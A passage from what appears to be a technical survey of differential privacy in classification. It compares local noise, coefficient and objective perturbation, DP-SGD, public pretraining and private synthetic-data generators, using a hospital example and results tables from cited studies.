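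Ha and colleagues propose the reshaping in the table. Some changes in a classifier's input affect its output more than others. If a decision depends only on which side of a line a point is on, noise along the line does not change the decision, however large it is. In the CIFAR-10 test, a linear classifier with ten outputs reacts to at most 10 independent directions out of 64.

Ha and colleagues use public images to measure how much a small change in each direction affects the output. The user's device stretches the summary along the important directions, shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length, and adds ordinary noise. Reversing the stretch shrinks the noise in the important directions and enlarges it in the others. The privacy guarantee stays the same because the fixed length limits the sensitivity and the stretching depends only on public data.

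When Ha and colleagues replaced the chosen directions with random ones, or with the directions in which the data vary most, accuracy fell back to about 10%. Shortening the summaries further usually helped, even though it distorted them, because it allowed less noise. The method also kept some of its advantage when the private images were brighter, foggier or more blurred than the public ones.

Even so, the best result at ε = 10 is 24 points below the noise-free accuracy, and at ε = 1 every method is close to guessing. The reshaping also requires a public classifier that already performs the task well. A hospital whose records are the only data on a disease has no such classifier and would have to use one trained for a related task.

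### Predicting the damage in advance

Before sending anything, users might want to know how much noise a classifier can tolerate. In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Zheng and Hu calculate a lower limit using both the distance each feature can move before the prediction might change and the probability that the noise stays within that distance.

Suppose a prediction stays the same as long as a feature between 0 and 1 moves by no more than 0.3. Laplace noise stays within that distance with probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε), or about 45% at ε = 2. At the same ε, the piecewise mechanism stays within it about 85% of the time. It draws a value from a window around the true one with high probability and otherwise from the rest of the range, so it never produces impossible values. It gave the best results in most of Zheng and Hu's tests, though no mechanism was best at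 every ε.

One of their examples is a stroke-prediction model and the record of a 79-year-old with a body mass index of 24, where both figures are secret. For logistic regression, the prediction stays the same as long as the rescaled age remains above 0.63, whatever the body mass index. Their formula for the piecewise mechanism then gives these probabilities of an unchanged prediction:

| ε for each feature | Total ε | Prediction unchanged |
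|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 48% |
| 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 2 | 4 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 | 91% |

Replacing the age with a completely random one would leave the prediction unchanged 37% of the time, so at a total ε of 1 the noised record is only slightly more useful than no record. Noise affected a random forest, which combines many decision trees, more than it affected logistic regression, because small changes in age or body mass index could move a record across one of the forest's many boundaries.

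The calculation becomes much less useful as the number of features grows, because the probabilities for the individual features are multiplied together. Zheng and Hu also tested handwritten digits reduced to 49 pixels. If each pixel has an 85% chance of staying within its tolerance, the chance that all 49 do is less than 0.1%. Measured performance was better than the formula's lower limit, since a classifier can often recognise a digit with several wrong pixels. The lower limit for the best mechanism did not rise noticeably until ε exceeded 4 per pixel, or 196 for the whole image.

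### Early noise against later noise

The experimental evidence is less clear-cut than the √n gap, which suggests that a trusted holder should always add noise as late as possible. In *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020) compared adding noise to the training data with adding it to the gradients of neural networks and to the finished parameters of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. They used synthetic data, images, purchase records and film ratings, and attacked the resulting models with membership inference and by trying to recover a missing attribute.

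They found that, for a given level of performance, later noise allows a stronger formal guarantee, as the theory predicts. But they concluded that when privacy requirements are strict, noise on the training data reduces performance less than later noise does. Bernau and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference*, found that neither local nor central noise was consistently better.

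These findings are easier to reconcile if equal ε need not mean equal resistance to attacks. With local noise, ε limits what someone can learn from a single noised record. A classifier trained on thousands of such records blends them and usually reveals much less about each one. With later noise, ε limits what someone can learn from the classifier itself. At the same ε, a classifier trained on noised records should therefore be harder to attack. If the two methods are compared at equal attack success instead, that classifier can use a larger ε and less noise, which can cancel much of the √n gap.

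The hospital would not get this benefit if it shared the noised records. An attacker could then study a patient's noised record directly rather than through a classifier, and the patient would have only the protection that the local ε provides. Tests that attack only the finished classifier are relevant when the noised records stay with whoever trains the classifier.

There is another problem with the comparison. The input-noise algorithm that Zhao and colleagues describe perturbs every feature but leaves the labels exact. If the label is a diagnosis, the most sensitive item in the record has no protection at all, and the classifier has an advantage over one trained with both noised. The other studies differ just as much in what their ε covers:

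| Study | What receives noise | What the stated ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Bai | Training features and labels, or one right-or-wrong answer | Everything a participant sends |
| Ha and colleagues | 64 numbers sent for a prediction | The whole image |
| Zheng and Hu | Features sent for a prediction | One feature, so the total is 2ε or 49ε |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training features | All features together, but not the label |

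An ε of 4 in Zheng and Hu's digit test thus adds up to 196, a far weaker guarantee than an ε of 10 in the CIFAR-10 test. For the digits and for a dataset of bank customers, Zheng and Hu also let the guarantee fail with a probability of 0.1. Most of the mechanisms used that allowance to send the raw data one time in ten, which would leave about 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients with no protection.

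## Adding noise during training or to the finished model

A hospital that trains its own classifier can use the exact records and add noise either to each step of training or to the finished coefficients. Both methods are forms of central DP, so they need far less noise than perturbing each record does. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the numbers of training records and coefficients.

### Noise on the finished coefficients

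Logistic regression finds the coefficients that minimise the average error on the training records plus a penalty on large coefficients, λ/2 times their squared length. This penalty, known as regularisation, normally prevents overfitting. In private training it also limits how much one patient's record can change the coefficients.

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive the limit for records scaled to a length of at most 1. Replacing one of n records changes the slope of the minimised function by at most 2/n at any point. The penalty makes the function curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so the replacement can shift the minimum by at most 2/(nλ), which is the sensitivity.

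The hospital then adds a random vector to the coefficients. All directions are equally likely, and the density falls exponentially with the vector's length, as in a Laplace distribution. This noise gives pure DP. With d coefficients and n records, its average length is 2d/(nλε). For d = 20, λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the average length is 0.4 with 10,000 records and 4 with 1,000.

For a patient whose record has length 1, the noise shifts the logarithm of the predicted odds by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.09 when the hospital has 10,000 training records and 0.92 when it has 1,000. If the exact coefficients give the patient a 10% risk, a shift of one standard deviation changes it to 9% or 11% at the larger hospital and to 4% or 22% at the smaller one.

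A larger λ reduces the noise in proportion but pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the best λ with noise may differ from the best one without it. The proof also excludes the popular penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, because that penalty does not curve, and it requires a smoothed error function for support vector machines, another standard type of classifier. Those with curved boundaries store some training records inside the classifier, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace those records with random features.

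### Noise on the function being minimised

Objective perturbation adds the noise before fitting the model. The hospital draws a random vector and tilts the function slightly in that direction. It then publishes the model that minimizes the tilted function, without adding more noise.

With 10,000 records and the same settings as before, the tilt has an average slope of about 0.004. In a direction where only the penalty curves the function, the tilt moves the minimum by 0.004/0.01 = 0.4, as much as noise on the coefficients would. The records add curvature in the directions that matter for predictions, so the minimum moves less there. Much of the disturbance therefore falls on combinations of coefficients that hardly affect predictions. On demographic and benchmark data, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that objective perturbation generally outperformed noise on the coefficients.

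The method uses part of its privacy budget for a correction term, about 0.005 of a total ε of 1 with 10,000 records and about 0.05 with 1,000. Its proof assumes that the software finds the exact minimum, but ordinary fitting programs stop when they are close to it.

### DP-SGD step by step

These methods depend on the error function having a single minimum that one record can move only a little. A neural network's error function has many minima, and changing one record could lead training to a different one. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) point out that there is generally no useful limit on how much the final parameters depend on the data, and that adding enough noise for the worst case would make the model useless. They therefore control each record's influence during training.

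Their method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The gradient of a record is the direction in parameter space in which the error on that record rises fastest, and training repeatedly moves the parameters the opposite way. One step of DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Sample a batch by including each of the n records independently with probability q = B/n, where B is the intended batch size.
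2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than the limit C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every component of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier, and divide by B.
6. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.
7. Update the privacy account, and stop when the budget runs out.

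Ordinary training sometimes uses clipping too, but clipping the average gradient is usually enough. DP-SGD has to clip every record's gradient, which makes training slower and uses more memory. It also rules out batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers that rescales each image's values using the other images in the batch, because one patient's image would then affect the gradients of all the others.

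The accounting relies on random sampling. A patient who has only a 1% chance of being in the batch loses less privacy than one who is certainly in it: a step with ε = 1 for the batch has an ε of only about 0.017 for the whole dataset. Adding up thousands of such steps by the advanced composition theorem still overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues track the privacy loss more closely. For a given output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the record. It varies from step to step and is usually far below its worst case. Their moments accountant computes

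α(λ) = ln E[e^(λ × privacy loss)]

for many values of λ (which has nothing to do with the regularisation λ above). It adds these quantities over all steps and converts the total to a guarantee with δ = e^(α(λ) − λε), using whichever λ gives the smallest δ. In their example, each batch contains 1% of the records, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training takes 10,000 steps. Advanced composition gives ε = 9.34, and the moments accountant gives 1.26 for exactly the same training.

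A newer, tighter privacy accountant can make a result look better at a given ε without changing the training. Another problem is that many programs shuffle the records and split them into batches, as Abadi and colleagues did for efficiency, but the analysis assumes that each record is sampled independently. The stated ε therefore applies to a slightly different procedure from the one that produced the model.

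### Bias from clipping and variance from noise

Clipping damages training differently from noise because it introduces a bias. Suppose nine records in a batch have gradients of length 0.5 pointing right, and a tenth has a gradient of length 6 pointing left. Their sum is 1.5 to the left. With a clipping limit of 1, the sum becomes 3.5 to the right, so the model moves the wrong way before any noise is added. This error recurs whenever similar records come up, and neither more steps nor a larger batch removes it. Records that the model gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most.

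The noise, by contrast, has an average of zero, so it partly cancels over many steps. Raising the clipping limit to 6 would remove the bias in this example but make the noise six times as large. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, note that clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any function, so DP-SGD is not simply minimising a modified error.

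The noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about σC√p/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping limit, p is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. For a model with a million parameters, with σ and C both set to 1, this length is 3.9 at a batch size of 256 and 0.24 at 4,096. The average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than 1, and is usually much shorter because the gradients of different records point in different directions. At the smaller batch size, the noise is therefore at least 3.9 times as long as the average clipped gradient.

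Training can still work because the noise is spread over a million directions. At batch size 256, the noise along the true gradient has a standard deviation of only 1/256, or about 0.004. The signal also accumulates faster than the noise. If the average gradient has a length of 0.1, the noise in a single step is 39 times as long as the signal. If that gradient kept pointing the same way for 1,000 steps, the total signal would be 100 and the total noise about 123. This calculation is optimistic because real gradients change direction during training.

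After careful tuning, De and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 with a 40-layer network. This contradicted several research groups, which had concluded that large networks were unsuitable for private training because the noise grows with √p.

### What a larger batch costs

A batch of 4,096 makes the noise in the average 16 times smaller than a batch of 256, but each patient is also 16 times as likely to be in it. For T steps, Abadi and colleagues prove that a noise multiplier of

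σ = constant × q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough, within a certain range of settings. For a fixed σ, ε therefore grows in proportion to q√T. If the number of passes over the data stays the same, the larger batch needs only a sixteenth as many steps, so ε rises about fourfold. In their example, it would rise from 1.26 to about 5. If the number of steps stays the same, ε rises about 16-fold.

The hospital could instead keep ε fixed and raise σ. With the same number of passes, σ has to be four times as large, so the noise in the average falls from 3.9 to about 1 instead of 0.24. With the same number of steps, σ has to be 16 times as large, and the noise stays at 3.9. By this formula, a larger batch at a fixed ε reduces the noise in each step only if training takes fewer steps.

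In practice large batches help more than the formula predicts, partly because it underestimates the σ that small batches need. At the very small σ it gives them, random sampling adds little privacy. De and colleagues found that larger batches improved accuracy but, beyond a certain size, needed more passes over the data. They also found that the best number of steps depended on batch size.

If the number of passes over the data is fixed, larger batches can leave a small dataset with too few training steps. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 while keeping to 20 passes. Results improved in 80% of their experiments on 224,316 chest X-rays, but not on 35,126 retinal images, where 20 passes amount to only about 170 steps. Training longer restored some of the benefit.

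### The penalty on four datasets

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) studied whether groups of users can steer a model by changing their own data, and whether DP-SGD prevents it. As a by-product, it measured test accuracy for six values of ε and three clipping limits on four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits, résumés that a language model labels with skills, and records from a bank's marketing campaign. The clipping limits were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the gradient lengths in ordinary training. The table gives the accuracy for the best and worst of the three limits.

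| Dataset | No noise | ε = 15, best / worst | ε = 5, best / worst | ε = 1, best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 73% / 48% | 71% / 44% | 57% / 29% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% / 91% | 97% / 90% | 95% / 81% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% / 86% | 86% / 85% | 86% / 84% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 83% / 82% | 83% / 82% | 83% / 74% |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, a bad clipping limit lowers accuracy by 28 points compared with the best one. Going from ε = 15 to ε = 1 with the best limit lowers it by only 16 points. The best limit also varied by dataset, as the lowest of the three was best on CIFAR-10 and worst on MNIST.

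Part of this spread may come from undertraining more than from clipping itself. In standard DP-SGD, a lower limit also shortens every step, so a model can train too little unless someone raises the learning rate to match. De and colleagues avoid this by dividing the clipped gradients and the noise by the limit, C. Solanki and colleagues also tried automatic clipping, which divides each gradient by approximately its own length, so nobody has to choose a limit.

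The résumé classifier loses 10 points at ε = 15 and hardly any more as the noise grows considerably, so noise probably does not explain most of the loss. Clipping, the training settings or a tendency to fall back on the most common labels could each produce this pattern. The bank classifier loses nothing with a good limit. It has a single hidden layer of 128 units, so the noise has few parameters to disturb, and Solanki and colleagues suggest that the noise may even have reduced overfitting.

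The study was not designed to maximise accuracy, so these figures are not the lowest penalties achievable. They also make DP-SGD look slightly better than it is. Choosing limits from the gradient lengths in noise-free training uses the private records, and the stated ε does not account for this. The CIFAR-10 model had also already been trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, which helped its accuracy.

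### How the penalty has fallen

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using a CIFAR-10 network that started from layers trained on CIFAR-100. Without such pretraining, the best published CIFAR-10 accuracy at a similar ε was 71.7% until 2022, when De and colleagues raised it to 81.4%.

They did so with fairly simple changes. They used large batches and replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales the values within each image separately. They also standardised the network's weights and averaged the parameters over recent training steps, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. Finally, they averaged each image's gradient over several shifted or mirrored copies before clipping, so the copies counted as a single record. Together, these changes raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from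 50.8% to 79.7%.

Pretraining made a much larger difference. Here the network first trains without noise on public data, and DP-SGD then only adapts it to the private records. The results of De and colleagues show the effect:

| Private dataset | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
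| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 70.3% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | none | – | – | – | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

ImageNet is a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of billions of images. On CIFAR-10, the same type of network reaches more than 95% accuracy with ordinary training, so private training without public data lowers accuracy by about 38 points at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 8. On ImageNet, the pretrained network reaches 88.5% without noise, and private training lowers this by 4 points at ε = 1 and 2 at ε = 8. De and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

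Pretraining helps because the network can already extract edges, textures and shapes. Training on the private records only has to relate these features to the labels, which takes fewer steps. If only the last layer changes, the noise also affects far fewer parameters.

Progress without public data has been slower. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3% by pretraining on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data. On ImageNet, the best result at ε = 8 that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites is 39.2%, far below what ordinary training achieves. The 32.4% result it improved on took four days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, according to the same paper. In that paper, a small network pretrained on ImageNet reached between 92% and 94% on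 CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, depending on the private method, compared with 97% without noise.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without pretraining, far better than any of the figures above. The method protects only the images and treats the labels as public, which makes the task easier than the one DP-SGD solves. It adds noise to the class probabilities that the network outputs. The privacy proof has a gap because it classes everything computed afterwards as post-processing, even though the gradients also depend on the raw image. In the first layer, for example, the gradient of a weight is proportional to the pixel value that the weight multiplies. The stated ε therefore does not cover what training reveals, and the result cannot show how much accuracy is lost under a real guarantee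 of ε = 1.

Because such errors are common, the public leaderboard of Mokhtari and colleagues lists every result as unverified until someone reproduces it and checks the proof.

### Does pretraining on public data count?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini criticise the reliance on public pretraining in a position paper, partly because they consider the usual tests too easy. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of everyday objects, so a network pretrained on one has already learned most of what it needs for the other. Medical images look very different and are rare in public collections. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore be weak evidence that a network would classify hospital images well.

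The other concern is that the stated ε does not cover the people in the public data. Photographs on the web can be sensitive even if anyone can download them, and the people who posted them did not agree to have a model trained on them. Outsiders also cannot inspect internal collections such as JFT-4B.

Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, tested the first concern on the chest X-rays and the retinal images. They measured AUC and ran each configuration three times. ScatterNet, in the first row, extracts features with fixed mathematical filters, so its feature extractor needs no training data, public or private.

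| Model | Public data | X-rays: ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No noise | Retinas: ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet and a small network | none | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Wide-ResNet | none | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ViT-G/14 and a small network | LAION-2B, from the web | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

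The concern is largely justified. The Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet reaches 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but at the same ε it hardly beats the ScatterNet on X-rays. The large ViT-G/14 model recognises CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly before any training on them, but on the retinal images it starts at an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. The techniques that De and colleagues developed on CIFAR-10 did not reliably work on other datasets either. Normalisation usually helped, but averaging over altered copies of each image generally helped only on the X-rays, and averaging the parameters helped only occasionally.

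Pretraining on everyday photographs still helps in medicine. On the retinal images at ε = 8, it gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the best model without public data. The benefit was smaller at ε = 1, where the noise makes the pretrained network harder to adapt. Larger public collections and more tuning can improve results further. For the X-rays, the best private result that Mokhtari and colleagues cite is from *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023), with an AUC of 0.863 at ε = 1 and 0.892 at ε = 8. The best result without privacy is 0.937.

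The table also shows how much the loss depends on the baseline. On the X-rays, noise at ε = 1 lowers the ScatterNet's AUC by only about 0.02. But a hospital without privacy constraints or public data would choose the Wide-ResNet, which reaches 0.87, so the real loss from adding privacy is about 0.09. The noise-free models were also not fully tuned. With better normalisation, larger batches and other improvements, the ScatterNet reached 0.82 on the X-rays at ε = 3, above the 0.81 listed for it without noise.

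Defenders of public pretraining can only partly answer the second concern. The guarantee for the hospital's own patients holds whatever public data is used, unless the public collection also includes some of their images. A hospital can also choose a curated dataset whose subjects gave consent, or avoid other people's data altogether by using fixed filters or random artificial images. These alternatives reduce accuracy on most of the tasks above. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each source of public data, including none. They also want to see how well the pretrained model does without training on the private records, since a method that does no better has gained nothing from those records.

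### Better noise and more records

Standard DP-SGD adds independent noise at every step, so the errors accumulate. Correlated noise partly cancels the noise from earlier steps. Suppose training makes a single pass over the records in 1,024 batches. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each parameter at each step, the total noise at the end has a standard deviation of 32. A tree-based method adds noise to the sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 batches, and assembles any running total from at most ten blocks. Each record affects 11 blocks, so the noise on each block has to be √11 times as large. The noise in any running total then has a standard deviation of at most √(10 × 11), or about 10.5.

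This method does not need random sampling, which makes it useful when the trainer cannot choose who takes part in each step, as with phones that are online only some of the time. When random sampling is possible, it lets DP-SGD use less noise, which reduces the advantage of correlated noise.

The distribution of the noise can change too. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise barely varies. With a million parameters and a standard deviation of 1, it is almost always close to 1,000. In *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) choose a random direction, then draw the length from a separate distribution that makes small values more likely. For δ = 10⁻⁵, they recommend this method over classical Gaussian noise whenever the output has at least 14 dimensions, which would include the hospital's 20 coefficients.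 The method made logistic regression and support vector machines more accurate under the same guarantee, and gave neural networks a stronger guarantee at similar accuracy. Some of the gain may come from using the classical Gaussian formula for comparison, since refined versions need less noise.

More records help every method in this section. For noise on the coefficients, the average length, 2d/(nλε), depends on n and ε only through their product. The same is true of DP-SGD, where substituting the formula for σ makes the length of the noise proportional to √(pT)/(nε) and the batch size cancels out. A hospital with ten times as many records can therefore have the same noise at a tenth of the ε. Large collections can thus use privacy budgets that would make a model trained on a small collection useless, which gives hospitals a reason to pool their data.

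The extra records need to come from different people, though. The 224,316 chest X-rays come from only 64,540 patients, about 3.5 images each, and the ε in these experiments applies to a single image. By group privacy, an ε of 8 per image becomes about 28 for a patient with the average number of images, and higher for patients with more.

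## Sharing synthetic records made under differential privacy

A hospital that wants to share whole records, rather than just a classifier, can publish synthetic ones. It takes noisy measurements of its real records, fits a generator to these measurements and draws synthetic records from the generator. Only the measurements use privacy budget, because the later steps are post-processing.

Recipients can keep private synthetic records indefinitely and use them to train and tune any number of classifiers, as Kurakin (2023) points out in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*. Kurakin adds that generating good private records is much harder than training a private model. A classifier needs to learn only the relation between the features and one label, while the records should reproduce the relations among all the columns.

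### Choosing what to measure

Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 records has 20 yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the total ε is 1. A table with a cell for every combination would preserve everything, but it has 2²¹ cells, about 2.1 million, and more than 99.5% of them are empty. One patient changes one cell by 1, so the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of only 1.4, but the empty cells get noise too. After the hospital sets negative counts to zero, the empty cells contain about a million nonexistent patients, so about 99% of the artificial records would come from noise.

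Small tables avoid this. The hospital could pick ten features and count how many sick and healthy patients have each one. At ε = 0.1 per table, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 14. If each feature and the diagnosis split the patients in half, each cell contains about 2,500 patients, and the error is about 0.6%. If only 10% of patients are sick, their cells contain about 500 each, and the error is about 3%. To make a record, the generator draws a diagnosis and then draws each feature at its noisy rate for that diagnosis.

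Splitting the privacy budget across all 20 features leaves ε = 0.05 for each table. When the hospital instead perturbed every record at this ε per feature, the measured difference between 1,000 sick and 9,000 healthy patients had an error of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error with tables is about 0.02.

Synthetic records lose every relation that nobody measured. Suppose two drugs each cause an illness but cancel each other out, so the sick patients are exactly those who take only one of them. If half of 10,000 patients take each drug, independently of the other, both feature-by-label tables have 2,500 patients in every cell. A classifier could learn to predict this illness perfectly from the real records, but it would learn nothing from synthetic records based on these tables.

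A table of both drugs and the diagnosis would reveal the pattern, but the hospital would have to know which of the 190 pairs of features to measure. Measuring all 190 pairs adds noise of about 270 to cell counts of about 1,250. Measuring all 1,140 groups of three features adds noise of about 1,600 to cell counts of about 625.

### Methods based on small tables

Much of the research therefore concerns which small tables, or marginals, to measure. PrivBayes arranges the columns in a network in which each column depends on a few others, then adds Laplace noise to the corresponding tables. It chooses the network with the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random, favoring higher scores but limiting how much any single record can change the odds. MST looks for strongly correlated columns and fits a graphical model to their noisy tables. MST's predecessor won a NIST competition in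 2018.

AIM (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) chooses its tables one at a time. In each round, it selects a table, favouring those that the current artificial distribution reproduces badly, measures it with Gaussian noise, and refits the distribution to all the measurements so far (*Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models*, 2024). The selection score penalises large tables because their many cells collect more noise. Each round uses privacy budget for one selection and one measurement, according to *PRISMA* (2026), which applies AIM to data from cars.

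Choosing tables step by step avoids using privacy budget on redundant ones. If age fully explains why blood pressure and cholesterol rise together, a generator that already has a table of each against age gains nothing from a table of blood pressure against cholesterol. A method that scores all pairs at the start might still select that table because the two are strongly correlated. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point.

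*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) gives up some of that flexibility so that a reviewer can inspect every number before it leaves the institution. The method fixes its tables before the release, dividing people into groups and releasing a noisy histogram of every column for each group and outcome. The groups don't overlap, so releasing a histogram for all of them uses no more of the privacy budget than releasing it for one. Adult is a set of US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. At ε = 2, classifiers trained on the synthetic version came within 0.02 AUC of those trained on a real sample of the same size. The method reproduced pairs of columns less accurately than one that chooses its tables adaptively.

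### Methods that train a generator

Other methods train a neural network to imitate the records. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial records while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. DP-CTGAN and DP-WGAN use DP-SGD for this training. In PATE-GAN, several teacher discriminators, each with its own part of the real data, vote on whether a record looks real, and a student discriminator learns from the noisy result, while the generator has no access to the real records.

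Chen and colleagues left most GANs out of their comparison because they had performed poorly in earlier tests. They trained four types of classifier on synthetic records and tested them on real ones. Testing on real records matters because testing on synthetic ones can give a misleading estimate of how well a classifier works in practice, as *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2021) shows. The table gives average F1 scores. GEM fits a neural generator to noisy tables. TabDDPM, trained here with DP-SGD, is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into records.

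| Dataset | Real data | AIM, ε = 0.2 | AIM, ε = 1 | AIM, ε = 5 | GEM, ε = 1 | TabDDPM, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Census, employment | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Bank marketing | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Particle physics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Loans | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

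At ε = 1, AIM loses almost nothing on the census data and 0.05 to 0.08 on the bank and physics data. Making ε five times larger helps little or not at all on most of the datasets, so the remaining loss probably comes mainly from relations that the tables leave out. TabDDPM is among the best methods without privacy, but it did not converge well when trained with DP-SGD.

The study does not report MCC in its main results, but TabDDPM's MCC on the bank data may be close to 0. Its F1 score there is 0.47 at all three privacy budgets. About 12% of the customers in that dataset accepted the bank's offer, so if F1 is averaged over both classes, labeling every customer as refusing would also score 0.47, with an MCC of 0.

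Gene data gave a similar ranking. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generators on the activity of 978 genes in groups of about 1,000 and 5,000 cancer patients. The marginal method DP-PGM, at ε = 4, gave better classifiers than the other methods with a formal guarantee. DP-CTGAN was among the worst even at ε = 50. However, the classifiers trained on DP-PGM's records relied on largely different genes from those trained on real data, which would matter to anyone studying the disease.

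### Relations that small tables miss

Popular datasets may make the marginal methods look better than they are. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, trained decision trees of different depths on Adult and similar datasets. Shallow trees, which can combine only a few features, usually scored within 1% of deep ones, so little in these datasets depends on complicated combinations of features.

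The researchers then built a test like the two-drug example, in which the label depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even. At ε = 1 with five features, every earlier method they tried did no better than guessing, while their method, Tab-PE, reached an AUC of 0.8.

Tab-PE starts with random records. In each round it matches every real record to the most similar candidate, adds noise to the number of matches, keeps the candidates with the highest counts and produces altered copies of them. One person changes one count by 1 per round, however many columns there are. The method can thus preserve complicated relations without measuring them separately. It did better than AIM on two real datasets where deep trees have a clear advantage:

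| Accuracy at ε = 1 | Real data | Tab-PE | AIM | PrivSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Characters | 81% | 49% | 23% | 14% |
| Person Activity | 78% | 64% | 60% | 33% |

PrivSyn, another marginal method, has exactly the same accuracy and F1 as a classifier that puts every case in one class, so its MCC would be 0. On the usual datasets, Tab-PE was about 1 point less accurate than AIM. A hospital that doesn't know which situation it is in could compare shallow and deep trees on its own records. Publishing the result, or using it to choose a method, would use some privacy budget.

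### Comparison with direct private training

If the hospital wants only one classifier, it could train it privately without synthetic records. Experiments don't consistently show an advantage for direct training, though there should be one because the whole privacy budget goes to one task. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared the two approaches using logistic regression, a fairly weak baseline. On customer records with 108 yes-or-no features and 20 purchasing styles, training on PrivBayes records worked far better than direct training with objective perturbation. Training on PATE-GAN records also worked better than direct training in some tests on Adult and on Texas hospital discharges.

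Without pretraining, training an image classifier directly under differential privacy gives much higher accuracy than training it on synthetic records. A classifier trained on Tab-PE's records reached 54% accuracy on MNIST's digits at ε = 1, while Solanki and colleagues reached 95% with DP-SGD. Part of the gap arises because Tran and colleagues shrank the digits and treated the pixels as unrelated columns when they tested Tab-PE.

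A researcher can take a language model pretrained on public data, fine-tune it on private documents with DP-SGD, and use it to generate new ones. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) found that, at ε = 4, classifiers trained on such text performed about as well as classifiers trained directly on the private documents with differential privacy.

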